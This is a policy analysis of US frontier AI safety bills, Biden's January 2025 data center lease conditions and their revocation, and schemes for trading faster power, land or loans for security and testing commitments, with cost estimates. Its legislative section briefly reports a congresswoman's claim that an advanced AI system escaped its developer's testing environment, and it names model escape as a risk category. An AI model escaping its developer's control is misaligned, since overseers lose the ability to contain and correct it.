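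### The FRONTIER Act

In the same week as Trump's June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill called the Great American AI Act. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the bill would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years, given CAISI $100 million a year, and required large developers to write risk plans before releasing new models. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the preemption.

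On July 23 the two sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which became the main federal proposal on AI safety. A recent incident had helped their case. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

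Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, explains how it would work. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that Biden's order used, and sorts developers by size:

| Developer | Size over the previous three years | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
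| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, with an outside auditor to certify compliance |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending | Also have a licensed outside organization judge every six months whether the framework is adequate |

The important difference between the last two rows is that an auditor can certify that a company followed its own weak plan, while a licensed organization would have to say that the plan is weak. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

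King sees two gaps. A company could spend far more than $10 billion and escape the strictest duties because it has no revenue yet. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing.

The bill's preemption is much narrower than the June draft's. It would override new state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports for catastrophic risks, but leave states free to regulate most uses of AI. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had described the draft as "net-negative", called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

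The FRONTIER Act stalled amid a dispute over preemption, not data centers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since the bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that many Democrats considered the bill unacceptable because of preemption, and that party leaders resented Trahan for bypassing them. Cantwell published a plan for "constant oversight" of frontier models that did not mention preemption, and R Street's Adam Thierer responded that no deal was possible without preemption.

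Anthropic drafted its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

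Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. That is plausible, because the Commerce Department had met no such threshold in June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic had agreed to rewrite part of the draft. Anthropic's wish for a high legal bar is understandable, because it had suffered more than any other company from unpredictable federal action. But the draft also suggests how even a company that asks for regulation can weaken it.

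### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, puts their majorities at 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas about how companies test models before release. It also expects questions about what has happened to CAISI, which the administration has renamed again, this time with "Super Intelligence" in its name.

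Transformer's editor, Hashim (2026), is more optimistic about legislation. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* predicts a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. With 55 seats, Democrats would need five Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and then Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Democrats would also have to agree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, quote a party insider who said there was no plan, only "various tribes warring in the dark".

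Analysts disagree about whether AI helped the Democrats win. Hashim thinks it decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Hashim's view and the poll result can both be right, since voters often call an issue important even when they would have chosen the same party without it. The poll also grouped AI and data centers together, so it cannot show which of them worried people.

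If Congress passes a strong safety law in 2027, that will only partly support the party explanation, because interest began to revive months before the election and some Republicans helped revive it. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee and had promoted the March framework, said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for AI models that go rogue.

### Britain and the European Union

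Britain's center-left government planned AI infrastructure while delaying AI rules. Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In January 2025 it adopted an AI plan with special zones where data centers would get faster planning decisions and better access to power. It had not published a bill on frontier models by the end of that year.

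British press reports gave reasons other than the push to build for Britain's delay in regulating AI. Ministers did not want to fall out with the Trump administration, and later they wanted a broader bill that would also settle a bitter dispute over AI and copyright. Because concern about Washington's reaction caused part of the delay, Britain is not an independent test of whether a push to build stalls safety regulation. Its testing institute also kept working, under a new name that replaced "Safety" with "Security".

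The European Union is a better test because it already had an AI law. In 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for up to five very large AI computing centers and set a goal of at least tripling data center capacity within five to seven years. That November it proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. It said this was because technical standards were late, and it also wanted to reduce the burden on European companies.

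But the EU's duties for developers of the most capable models took effect on schedule in August 2025. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect their models from theft. The rules that the Commission wanted to delay mostly concern companies that use AI in sensitive areas, and few of those build large data centers. Europe started its building program and imposed new duties on frontier developers in the same year. Fear of falling behind economically explains the proposed delay better than a conflict with the building program does, and it also explains the program itself.

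### Cause, coincidence or common cause

The American evidence from 2025 best fits the explanation that the push to build and the stall in safety regulation had a common cause. The administration believed that the United States had to outpace China and that government mostly gets in the way, and these beliefs led it both to promote data centers and to drop safety duties. Coincidence is unlikely, because the same officials argued for both policies and put them in the same documents. In one clear case, the push to build directly displaced existing requirements, when a July 2025 order revoked Biden's conditions for data centers on federal land.

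The common-cause explanation had weakened by mid-2026. If a single belief had held the two policies together, a change in one should have come with a change in the other. But a frightening model led the White House to restrict releases, while officials apparently saw no need to build less. The two policies had the same supporters but did not depend on each other.

The best remaining argument that the push to build displaced safety regulation is about priorities in Congress. Party leaders chose what to bring to a vote, and in September 2026 the House passed its bill on data center costs while the FRONTIER Act was still in committee. Determined leaders could perhaps have found time for both. But more time would not have settled the dispute over preemption, which had blocked the FRONTIER Act since July. And the safety bills of 2024 had failed before the building program began.

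## What safety conditions did the January 2025 infrastructure order contain?

On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which offered to lease federal land to companies that would build frontier AI data centers on it and accept conditions. Four of the ten lease terms dealt with security or the risks of AI models. These would have required companies to protect model weights, let the AI Safety Institute study their models, take part in recurring national-security assessments and disclose their investors. None of the terms set a test that a model had to pass. President Trump revoked the order before the Energy Department had opened a competition for its land.

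*Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) applied its lease terms only to sites that the Defense and Energy departments picked from their own land. Biden wanted each department to pick at least three, if possible. A company building on private land had no obligations under the order, so the safety terms would have applied only to developers that wanted one of these few sites.

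### The timetable

Biden set a fast schedule:

- By February 28, 2025, the two departments would identify their sites.
- By March 31, they would open competitions for leases, which would close within 30 days.
- By June 30, they would announce the winners and settle how those companies could apply for leases.
- By the end of 2025, agencies would aim to issue all construction permits.
- By January 1, 2026, companies would aim to start building, and by December 31, 2027, to run at full capacity.

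Before receiving a lease, applicants had to describe the frontier training they planned to do at the site and propose security measures, including rules on who could enter. The departments would then weigh at least 16 considerations, one of which was the applicant's safety and security measures and its ability to carry them out. Biden did not specify how much each consideration should count, so a strong safety plan might have mattered a lot or very little.

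### Four terms on security and AI risk

The first safety term required companies leasing the land to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. The standards would protect buildings, equipment, data and model weights, including those used off the site "in the course of work performed on the site". The Commerce Department, acting through NIST and the AI Safety Institute, would choose the standards from existing ones. NIST's guidelines are normally voluntary, but a lease would have made them contractual duties. The institute would also write new security guidelines for training and running frontier models.

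The condition closest to model testing required the owner or operator of a data center to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, under which the two would cooperate on research and evaluations to assess a model's "national-security or other significant risks". The requirement covered any model that a company developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored at the site, so a company could not have avoided evaluation by training a model elsewhere and running it on federal land. The phrase "other significant risks" was broad enough to include loss of control over AI.

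But Biden did not specify which tests the institute would run, how early it would get access to a model, or what would follow from a bad result. A company could have signed the memorandum, cooperated fully, learned that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, and released it anyway without breaking this term. Biden also allowed different companies to own a data center, operate it and work in it, so a cloud company that rented its chips to a developer might have signed without having any right to hand over the developer's models.

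Lessees also had to take "appropriate steps" to help the government use AI for defense and intelligence, including working with agencies to regularly assess the national security implications of models developed on federal sites. The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* describes the evaluations as covering both a model's risks and its usefulness for national security. Repeated assessments could catch abilities that a single early test misses. Unlike the memorandum, this term left out models that a company trained elsewhere and only ran at the site.

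The last safety term required companies to report who was financing the data center and the AI models operating in it, as far as agencies needed this to judge national security risks. It also required them to limit the involvement of anyone the Defense or Energy secretary considered a security concern. A foreign government can gain influence over a data center by investing in it as well as by hacking it, and security standards do little about investment.

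### Power, costs and labor

Most of the other terms had nothing to do with AI risk. Lessees would have to:

- secure enough new clean power to match the data center's electricity use hour by hour;
- pay all costs, including environmental reviews, power lines, eventual demolition and a fair market rent;
- buy an appropriate share of advanced chips made in the United States, or plan to qualify such chips for later use;
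- plan to offer spare computing power to startups and small firms.

The order made labor standards, such as paying prevailing wages, a factor in choosing who would get the leases. They were not among the ten lease terms, although the White House listed them as lease obligations.

Biden's order was much more detailed about electricity than about model evaluation. It required clean power to be matched to the data center's electricity use hour by hour and to be deliverable to the site. Gas plants counted as clean only if they captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide and stored it permanently.

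### How much the secretaries could leave out

Biden told the two secretaries to require the ten terms, "as appropriate", only to the extent that their legal powers allowed and that doing so was consistent with national defense, national security or the public interest. The limit to legal powers is routine, because a president cannot give agencies powers that Congress has not given them. But the public interest test gave the secretaries more discretion. A secretary who thought that model evaluations would delay an important project could have decided that requiring them was not in the public interest.

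Several terms had their own qualifications. Lessees had to help with the recurring assessments only "as appropriate" and as far as legal authorities allowed, and the secretaries would decide which investors to exclude. The duty to sign the memorandum was firmer, but the order left the memorandum's content open. An administration could have met these terms with anything from serious testing to a short document and an annual meeting, depending on how much it cared about AI risk.

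It is also unclear what penalties a company would have faced for a breach. In the order, Biden mentioned penalties only for separate regulations on protecting computing hardware, which the Defense Department had a year to write and the Energy Department would largely copy. The consequences of breaking the other safety terms would have depended on each lease. Because a company's stated duty was to sign the memorandum, one that signed and then cooperated badly might not have broken its lease.

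The obvious remedy for a serious breach is to end the lease. A company with billions of dollars of equipment on the site would have had a lot to lose, but it would also have had reason to doubt the threat, because the government wanted the data center too. Ending a lease would also have been too harsh for a small breach, such as giving the institute access a month late. The secretaries could have written fines or temporary suspensions into the leases, but Biden did not tell them to. Outsiders could not have made them do it either, since the order gave nobody a right to sue the government for leaving a term out.

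### What critics wanted changed

The most detailed criticism came from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wanted the government to help build AI data centers faster and demand better security in return. It found three gaps in Biden's order.

The first was permitting. Offering federal land can add delays as well as remove them, because NEPA requires environmental reviews. Biden had told agencies to assign staff to these projects and to carry out one broad environmental review that later reviews could build on. IFP thought this still left companies too uncertain about how long approval would take. It also saw no plan for the shortage of gas turbines. It wanted the president to use the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to require reports from AI developers, to speed up permits and prioritize data center orders for scarce equipment.

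IFP also objected to allowing only clean power. It argued that advanced geothermal plants and small nuclear reactors would take longer to scale up than efficient gas plants, which developers could build in as little as three years. But IFP itself reported that the largest turbine maker was sold out beyond 2030, so dropping the clean-power term would not have given every developer quick access to gas power.

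The third objection was that the security terms were too weak to stop a capable foreign government from stealing AI models. IFP described the problem as a market failure. An AI company that pays for protection against the best state-backed hackers may fall behind its competitors, but the whole country suffers if someone steals its model. The government could fix this by offering faster power and permits only to companies with strong security.

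IFP listed existing security standards that companies should meet, including the strictest level of the Pentagon's certification for contractors, but acknowledged that these were not designed for AI data centers. It therefore wanted intelligence and defense agencies to test the data centers by attacking them, screen staff with sensitive access, and track equipment shipments for tampering. These measures were meant to keep models from being stolen. IFP's three objections did not include the evaluation memorandum, which dealt with the models' capabilities.

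### Six months in force

The Trump administration left the order in place at first but did not keep to its schedule. In April 2025, when the competitions should already have been under way, the Energy Department was still asking companies for ideas. Its *AI Infrastructure on DOE Lands Request for Information* promoted 16 possible sites as places for rapid construction. The department held no competition before June 30, so it had no winners to announce. The Defense Department does not appear to have opened one under the order either.

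Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23 through Executive Order 14318, which aimed to speed up permitting. In a fact sheet quoted by the National Law Review, the White House complained at the time that Biden's order would have burdened federal land with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements".

The complaint about climate was fair, since the order discusses clean power throughout. The complaint about diversity has less support in the text, which uses the word only once, in a passage on the geology of geothermal sites. Officials may have meant the labor standards, which Biden took from an earlier order, or the provisions on local communities.

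Neither part of the complaint concerned model evaluations or the security of model weights. The only clear criticism of the safety terms came from IFP, which had urged Trump to issue a new order with stricter security. Trump could have removed the clean-power term and kept the safety terms. His July order followed IFP's advice on permits and gas but not on security.

The administration therefore seems to have revoked the safety terms because they were in the same document as climate rules it disliked. This makes the revocation a weaker example of displacement than it first appears. The building program removed safety conditions, but no company had yet accepted them, and there is no sign that officials thought the conditions would slow construction.

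### What the Energy Department asked for instead

The day after the revocation, the Energy Department chose four sites for data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky. It opened competitions for them between September and the end of October. Perkins Coie's *Department Of Energy Solicits Proposals For AI Data Centers And Co-located Power* (2025) describes terms common to all four. Companies would take the land as it was, pay to build and eventually dismantle everything, and compete on the readiness of their technology, their finances and their plans for getting permits.

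The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) sets general lease requirements for Oak Ridge. These requirements differ from Biden's terms mainly on AI models and foreign ownership.

| Subject | Biden's order | Oak Ridge general lease requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Standards chosen by the Commerce Department, covering model weights by name | The Energy Department's security requirements for development and construction |
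| Model evaluation | Memorandum with the AI Safety Institute; recurring national-security assessments | None |
| Foreign influence | Reports on investors; the secretaries may limit a person's involvement | Majority American ownership and control; disclosure of foreign ties; reviews throughout the lease |
| Breach | Mostly left to each lease | The department may end the lease over a serious foreign-influence risk |

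The later terms were stricter on foreign influence. The department would not consider offers from foreign companies. Lessees had to report changes in their foreign ties within 15 business days, and the department could exclude a person or company from the project. If it could not reduce a serious risk enough, it could end the lease, and the company could not appeal the department's decision on the risk review. The department was thus willing to attach intrusive conditions to its land and enforce them with a real penalty, but it applied them to ownership, not to the models.

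Two other provisions probably would not help with AI safety. The first allowed officials to enter the property at reasonable times, which would let them inspect a building without giving them access to the models inside. In the second, the department prohibited any use that endangered the workforce, the community or the government. A lawyer might argue that this covers a dangerous model, but the prohibition appears in a list of activities that are incompatible with the site, so it was probably aimed at local hazards.

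The department reserved the right to add any other requirements needed to make a lease comply with the law and the department's own policies. If it adopted a policy on testing models, it could write that policy into a lease.

The Department of Energy's plans for Idaho had a similar emphasis. According to *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025), the department wanted "secure, scalable" computing and would favor projects that included new nuclear power. Applicants could also propose to share data or computing power with the government. Biden had similarly wanted to make commercial AI available for public purposes, but the department's plans left out the assessments he attached to that goal.

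### Where the projects stand

The department has since changed its choice of sites. In August 2026 it was turning down proposals for Oak Ridge for the time being, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. A spokesman said it would focus on completing and signing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth in Ohio, but had not ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge later. Portsmouth was not among the four sites of July 2025. The department announced the Portsmouth project in March 2026, according to the Associated Press article *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026).

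At Savannah River, Amentum would lease the land in phases and build a 1-gigawatt data center that runs on natural gas until nuclear power is ready. The NNSA (2026), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, said that Amentum's selection for negotiations was not a final award and that any agreement would depend on "safety and security evaluations". It listed these evaluations with permits and other federal approvals, so they probably concern the site and not the AI models. It is unclear whether the department chose anyone for Idaho, where it had expected to announce a decision in December 2025.

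Dropping Biden's conditions did not lead to quick leases. Thirteen months after the revocation, the department was still working to complete its agreements at Portsmouth and Paducah, and the Paducah campus is not due to be finished until 2031. Biden's schedule might have slipped too. For Idaho, the department expected 6 to 18 months of preparation and one to two years of construction. Counting from June 30, 2025, that would put the opening of a data center there between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. The building could therefore have met Biden's deadline of December 2027, but new nuclear or geothermal plants to power it could easily have taken longer.

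## How could government trade faster construction for safety commitments?

The government could offer AI developers faster access to power, land or loans, and require security, testing and reporting in return. Existing law gives it the most room to attach such terms to leases and loans. It has much less room with permits and grid connections, where Congress would probably have to change the law first. A developer could reasonably accept fairly strict duties if the deal saved it six months or so of construction. The government would have more trouble reaching companies that can do without the benefit, and enforcing the terms once a data center is running.

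### Special Compute Zones

The most detailed proposal is from IFP, the think tank that wanted stronger security terms in Biden's order on data centers (Executive Order 14141). IFP wants the government to set up "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts each. Five gigawatts was about 50 times the size of the biggest cluster in early 2025, and is still nearly five times the size of the largest data center operating in November 2026. The zones could be on federal land, at nuclear plants or retiring coal plants, or in areas suited to geothermal power.

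The government would give the zones priority for scarce equipment, lend money for new kinds of power plants, and exempt more activities from detailed environmental study. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version by IFP's Tim Fist on rebuilding.tech, explains that limiting the plan to certain places reduces the number of agencies and landowners who have to agree and lets companies share the cost of power lines.

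Companies would gain certainty as well as speed. In the talk *Compute in America*, Datta, one of the plan's designers, blames lawsuits for much of the delay in permitting, because agencies write longer reviews to protect themselves in court. His example is the Cardinal-Hickory power line, which entered public review in 2014, had its first approvals by 2020 and was finished only in 2024. An investor who cannot tell whether a project will take four years or ten will demand a higher return or stay away.

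In exchange, the builders, operators and users of the data centers would have to protect them against the most capable state-backed hackers. IFP sees a market failure in AI security, in which each developer spends too little for fear of falling behind, even if all of them would accept a rule that applied to everyone. The bargain is meant to correct this by giving developers that pay for protection their electricity sooner, so that they need not fall behind.

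Security against theft is much narrower than safety regulation. Protecting model weights contributes to safety, since a thief could remove a model's safeguards, but it doesn't restrict what the developer chooses to release.

IFP's reasoning could also justify requiring companies to test their models. A company that delays a model to test it may lose customers to a less careful rival, while other people bear most of the harm if the model is dangerous. But companies would be harder to persuade on testing than on security, because they already want to protect their models from theft, and a bad test result could force them to give up a product.

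A European version of the plan increases developers' duties more gradually. Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones* proposes zones starting at 200 megawatts, where officials would have 180 days to decide on a project that meets published criteria. If they missed the deadline, construction could begin. Permits for a European data center now often take more than 48 months. The proposal has three levels of security. Training a large foundation model would require the middle level, which includes hiring experts to try to break in (penetration testing). The strictest level, where intelligence agencies vet staff, would be for critical security uses. Because costs rise steeply from one level to the next, this proposal is cheaper for developers than IFP's plan, but it might leave a frontier model's weights less protected than IFP would like.

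### Which benefits can carry a safety duty?

An agency can attach a condition to a benefit only if Congress has given it the power to do so. In 2024, the Supreme Court told judges not to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. An agency's power to impose a model-safety duty therefore varies a lot from one benefit to another.

| Benefit | Room for a model-safety duty under existing law | Main practical weakness |
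|---|---|---|
| Lease of federal land | Wide | Most developers can build on private land |
| Federal loan | Fairly wide | The borrower is often a utility |
| Permit | Very little in the permit itself; perhaps more in priority treatment | Many projects need few federal permits |
| Tax break | None unless Congress writes it into the tax code | Tax officials know little about AI models |
| Grid access | Probably none without a new law | A developer may generate its own power |

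Leasing federal land gives the government its firmest basis for requiring safety commitments. AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) notes that the Constitution's Property Clause gives Congress full power over federal land. Congress has passed much of that power on to agencies. The law behind the Army's leases allows terms that promote the national defense or the public interest, which could plausibly include tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks. The Energy Department leases its land under the Atomic Energy Act. Tests of a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons would fit that law well, but a test of whether the model deceives its users would have a weaker connection.

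The government could also attach safety commitments to loans, because an agency that lends money can usually negotiate terms. It has attached security duties to funding before. In 2009 it required every company that received a Smart Grid Investment Grant to carry out a cybersecurity plan. But the borrower may be a utility, as in the Energy Department's $26.5 billion package, and the department would then have to make the utility pass the duty on to the data centers that buy its power. That would be hard to justify if most of the power went to households.

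Permits are a poor way to secure safety commitments. The Army Corps of Engineers' rules require conditions on a wetland permit to relate directly to the project's impacts, and the risks of an AI model have nothing to do with wetlands. NEPA does not help either, since it sets no standards that a project must meet. In a 2025 case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court ruled that NEPA does not require an agency to study the effects of separate projects that a new line might encourage. A court would therefore be unlikely to treat a future AI model as an environmental effect of a data center.

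The president has more freedom to choose which projects get priority. Trump's permitting order made projects eligible for help if they met a spending or electric load requirement, and a president could also require a safety commitment. A company that refused would still be entitled to a decision on its permits, but not to special help.

Tying a tax break to safety commitments would require an act of Congress, because tax officials cannot add conditions of their own. Congress set similar conditions in a 2022 law, which gave clean-energy projects a credit five times larger if they met rules on wages and apprenticeships. It could also add safety conditions to the 2025 law that lets companies deduct the full cost of data center equipment at once.

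Grid access matters most to many developers, but it is probably the hardest benefit to trade for safety commitments. FERC's job is to keep electricity rates and terms fair. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court held that FERC's predecessor could not use its duty to serve the "public interest" to impose a general ban on job discrimination by power companies. The same reasoning would apply to AI testing. FERC could require a data center to use less power during an emergency, but a rule requiring AI models to be tested for biological-weapon risks would need a new law.

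The First Amendment limits all of these bargains. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court distinguished conditions that define the funded program from conditions that control what a recipient says outside it. Requiring a company to give CAISI test results in confidence would probably be legally safer than requiring it to publish opinions about a model's dangers, especially if the model had no connection to the subsidized site.

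### What would the company owe?

A bargain should require something that developers are not already obliged to do, or the government would get nothing in return for faster construction. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses imminent danger. A federal lease that only repeated these deadlines would add little beyond getting the reports to a federal agency.

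Minimum security standards would add more, because the state laws mostly let companies design their own protections. Compulsory testing by CAISI would also add more, because its tests now depend on voluntary agreements. The contract would need to specify how long before release CAISI gets access and what happens if a test goes badly. A fairly modest rule would forbid release until the company had fixed the problem or explained in writing why the remaining risk was acceptable. A stricter rule would let the government decide whether the company could release the model. Many companies would see that as a licensing requirement, and it might make the land or loan unattractive.

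The duty also has to reach the company that trains the model, which may be a tenant of the company that signed the lease. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's 2025 offer at Oak Ridge, a leaseholder could not sublet or transfer the property without the department's written approval, which it could refuse for any justifiable reason. If the department had a policy on model testing, it could approve only tenants that agreed to the tests. Companies that rent computing power by the hour might not count as subtenants, so the lease would have to mention them separately.

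### Who checks, and what happens after a breach?

The cheapest way to check compliance is to have companies certify it themselves. False certification carries legal risks when federal benefits are involved. The law firm Perkins Coie warns developers that inaccurate information can lead to suspension from federal contracting or to liability under the False Claims Act, a fraud law that lets the government recover three times its losses and rewards employees who expose the fraud. But the Act only covers false statements, so a company that honestly describes weak tests has not committed fraud.

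Government experts can inspect more deeply. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is well suited to testing models, while the National Security Agency would be better at attacking a data center to find its weaknesses. The usual right to inspect a building does not cover the models inside, so the lease would have to give testers access to the models and their training records.

Outside auditors could do some of this work, though there may not be enough good ones. A 2025 draft of SB 53 required annual audits but delayed them to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law does not require audits. A federal bargain could phase in audits and let CAISI approve the auditors, so that companies could not simply choose the most lenient one.

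Safety commitments are harder to enforce after construction. Before then, the government can refuse to sign the lease and the company loses little. Afterwards, ending the lease is too drastic a penalty for most breaches, as it would have been under Biden's order. The Oak Ridge terms were even harsher, since the Energy Department could keep a company's buildings when a lease ended without paying for them.

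Smaller penalties would be more believable. The government could pay out a loan in stages, as IFP suggests for other reasons, with each payment made only if the company has met its duties so far. It could also approve a campus in phases or hold a deposit. AI Now wants automatic clawbacks, in which a company repays part of the benefit in proportion to its breach, without an official having to decide to act. AI Now would also require independent evidence of compliance and count a parent company's subsidiaries together, so that a company could not avoid its duties by moving a project into a new subsidiary.

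Courts often refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far above any likely loss, so a very large fine should be in a statute and not only in a lease. California's rejected 2024 bill based its penalties on a percentage of computing cost, as ZwillGen explains. SB 53 instead caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier data center.

### Chip factories, nuclear reactors and California

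The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidized chip factories, is the closest precedent for trading public money for security. Companies had to promise not to expand certain advanced production in countries such as China and show how they would protect their manufacturing methods. Under a Commerce Department rule, a company that broke the ban on sharing sensitive technology with certain foreign entities might have to repay its whole award.

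Other CHIPS conditions were weaker. AI Now reports that many were not legally binding and that officials dropped some while carrying out the program. The Commerce Department preferred applicants that promised to avoid stock buybacks, but the defense company BAE Systems received an early $35 million award during a multibillion-dollar buyback program. The department also asked large applicants for child-care plans, and critics said such aims distracted from building factories. A model-safety duty would be more closely related to an AI data center than child care is to a chip factory, but it would face the same complaint if officials added it to a long list of conditions.

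The government can later waive even a firm condition. In August 2025, as part of a deal for a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, the Trump administration gave up the clawback and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion in CHIPS grants that Intel had already received. Both parties to the contract wanted the change, so nobody was in a position to object.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 struck a different bargain by giving nuclear companies protection from lawsuits. Private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage from a nuclear accident, and companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. Congress added $500 million of government cover and limited total liability to the combined $560 million. Today each plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors share the excess cost, up to a total of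 roughly $16 billion. Companies owe nothing beyond that limit, although Congress has promised to consider further compensation. Operators must maintain their insurance, and they lose some of their usual defenses in court after a serious accident.

The nuclear bargain has two advantages over a land lease. First, its protection extends to reactors on private land, so operators cannot escape the duties by choosing another site. Second, every owner has a reason to care about the worst-run plant, because each may have to pay for another's accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up an institute to inspect its members' plants.

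A similar deal for AI might limit developers' liability for catastrophes if they accepted testing, insurance and a shared fund. But a company whose losses are capped has less reason to be careful. Safety licensing makes up for this in the nuclear industry, and AI has no comparable system. Insurers would also struggle to price an accident that has never happened. A federal limit on liability would override state law and reopen the dispute over preemption that stalled the FRONTIER Act.

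MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* explains that California's SB 53 creates no new liability for harm done by a model, unlike the 2024 bill. The law also does not protect developers from ordinary lawsuits, so the federal government could still offer that protection in exchange for safety commitments.

SB 53 put duties for developers and a public computing program, CalCompute, in one law. The California Legislature lists three sponsors, including Economic Security California Action, which has campaigned for public computing, and Encode, which works on AI safety. Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) describes CalCompute before it mentions the safety rules. Combining CalCompute with the safety rules may therefore have brought in supporters who would not have worked as hard for a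 bill on reporting alone.

But no developer receives computing time for obeying the law. The duties apply to every frontier developer, so California did not need their consent, and a company cannot avoid them by turning down a benefit. Under the California Legislature's *CA SB53*, the duties also took effect first, in January 2026, while CalCompute was to begin as a plan due by January 1, 2027, and only if the state provided money. In a Special Compute Zone, the danger would be that buildings go up first and the safety duties lag behind.

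*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check what the companies report. But the paper says California still needs better independent evaluation and fuller incident reports. Federal testers could help with both, which is one reason for a bargain to add to the state laws instead of replacing them.

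### What delay costs, and what compliance costs

Whether a developer would accept such a deal depends partly on what it pays for delay. IFP estimates that in 2024 a data center cost about $45,000 for each H100, then Nvidia's previous generation of AI processor. Spread over a four-year life, that is $11,250 a year. For 100,000 idle processors:

- $11,250 × 100,000 = $1.125 billion a year;
- $1.125 billion ÷ 12 = about $94 million a month, or $3.1 million a day.

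Electricity costs about 5 percent as much, or $55 million a year for the same processors. Paying double for power for a year would cost the developer less than leaving the processors idle for 18 days, so faster power is a better offer than cheaper power. A 5-gigawatt zone could run about 5.7 million of these processors, and leaving them idle for a month would cost about $5.4 billion.

No good estimate exists of what a full set of safety duties would cost a frontier developer, and AEI calls compliance estimates in general "notoriously unreliable", so the figures below are assumptions, set fairly high. Reporting takes 1,140 hours a year at $200 an hour. The number of hours is the highest of the chatbot estimates AEI collected for a proposed federal rule. Testing takes 50 staff costing $500,000 each, a $5 million annual audit and 1 percent of the processors' time. Protection against state-backed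 hackers adds 10 percent to the cost of the data center.

| Duty | Cost over four years | Idle time that costs the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | $0.9 million | 7 hours |
| Testing and audit | $165 million | 1.8 months |
| Strong security | $450 million | 4.8 months |
| All three | $616 million | 6.6 months |

On these assumptions, the bargain pays for itself if it gets the processors running at least six and a half months earlier. If the commitments covered only testing and reporting, a speedup of less than two months would be enough. The security IFP wants is the most expensive part, so if the government can ask for that, it can probably ask for model tests too.

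The result depends heavily on the guesses. If tests took 6 percent of the processors' time, the cost of testing and audits would rise to about $390 million, which would take 4.2 months to recover. If security added 20 percent to the cost of the data center, that extra cost would take 9.6 months to recover.

Newer prices change the monthly figure more than the conclusion. The campus planned at Paducah, at more than $100 billion for 1.8 gigawatts, provides a rough check for 2026. If every cabinet of 72 processors drew 100 kilowatts and nothing else used power, the campus would hold about 1.3 million processors at roughly $77,000 each. Leaving 100,000 of them idle for a month would then cost about $161 million. The estimate is crude because the buildings will last much longer than four years and cooling also needs power. But the break-even point for all three duties falls only to about six months.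 Security costs rise with the price of the data center, so 10 percent of an investment spread over 48 months always equals 4.8 months of idleness.

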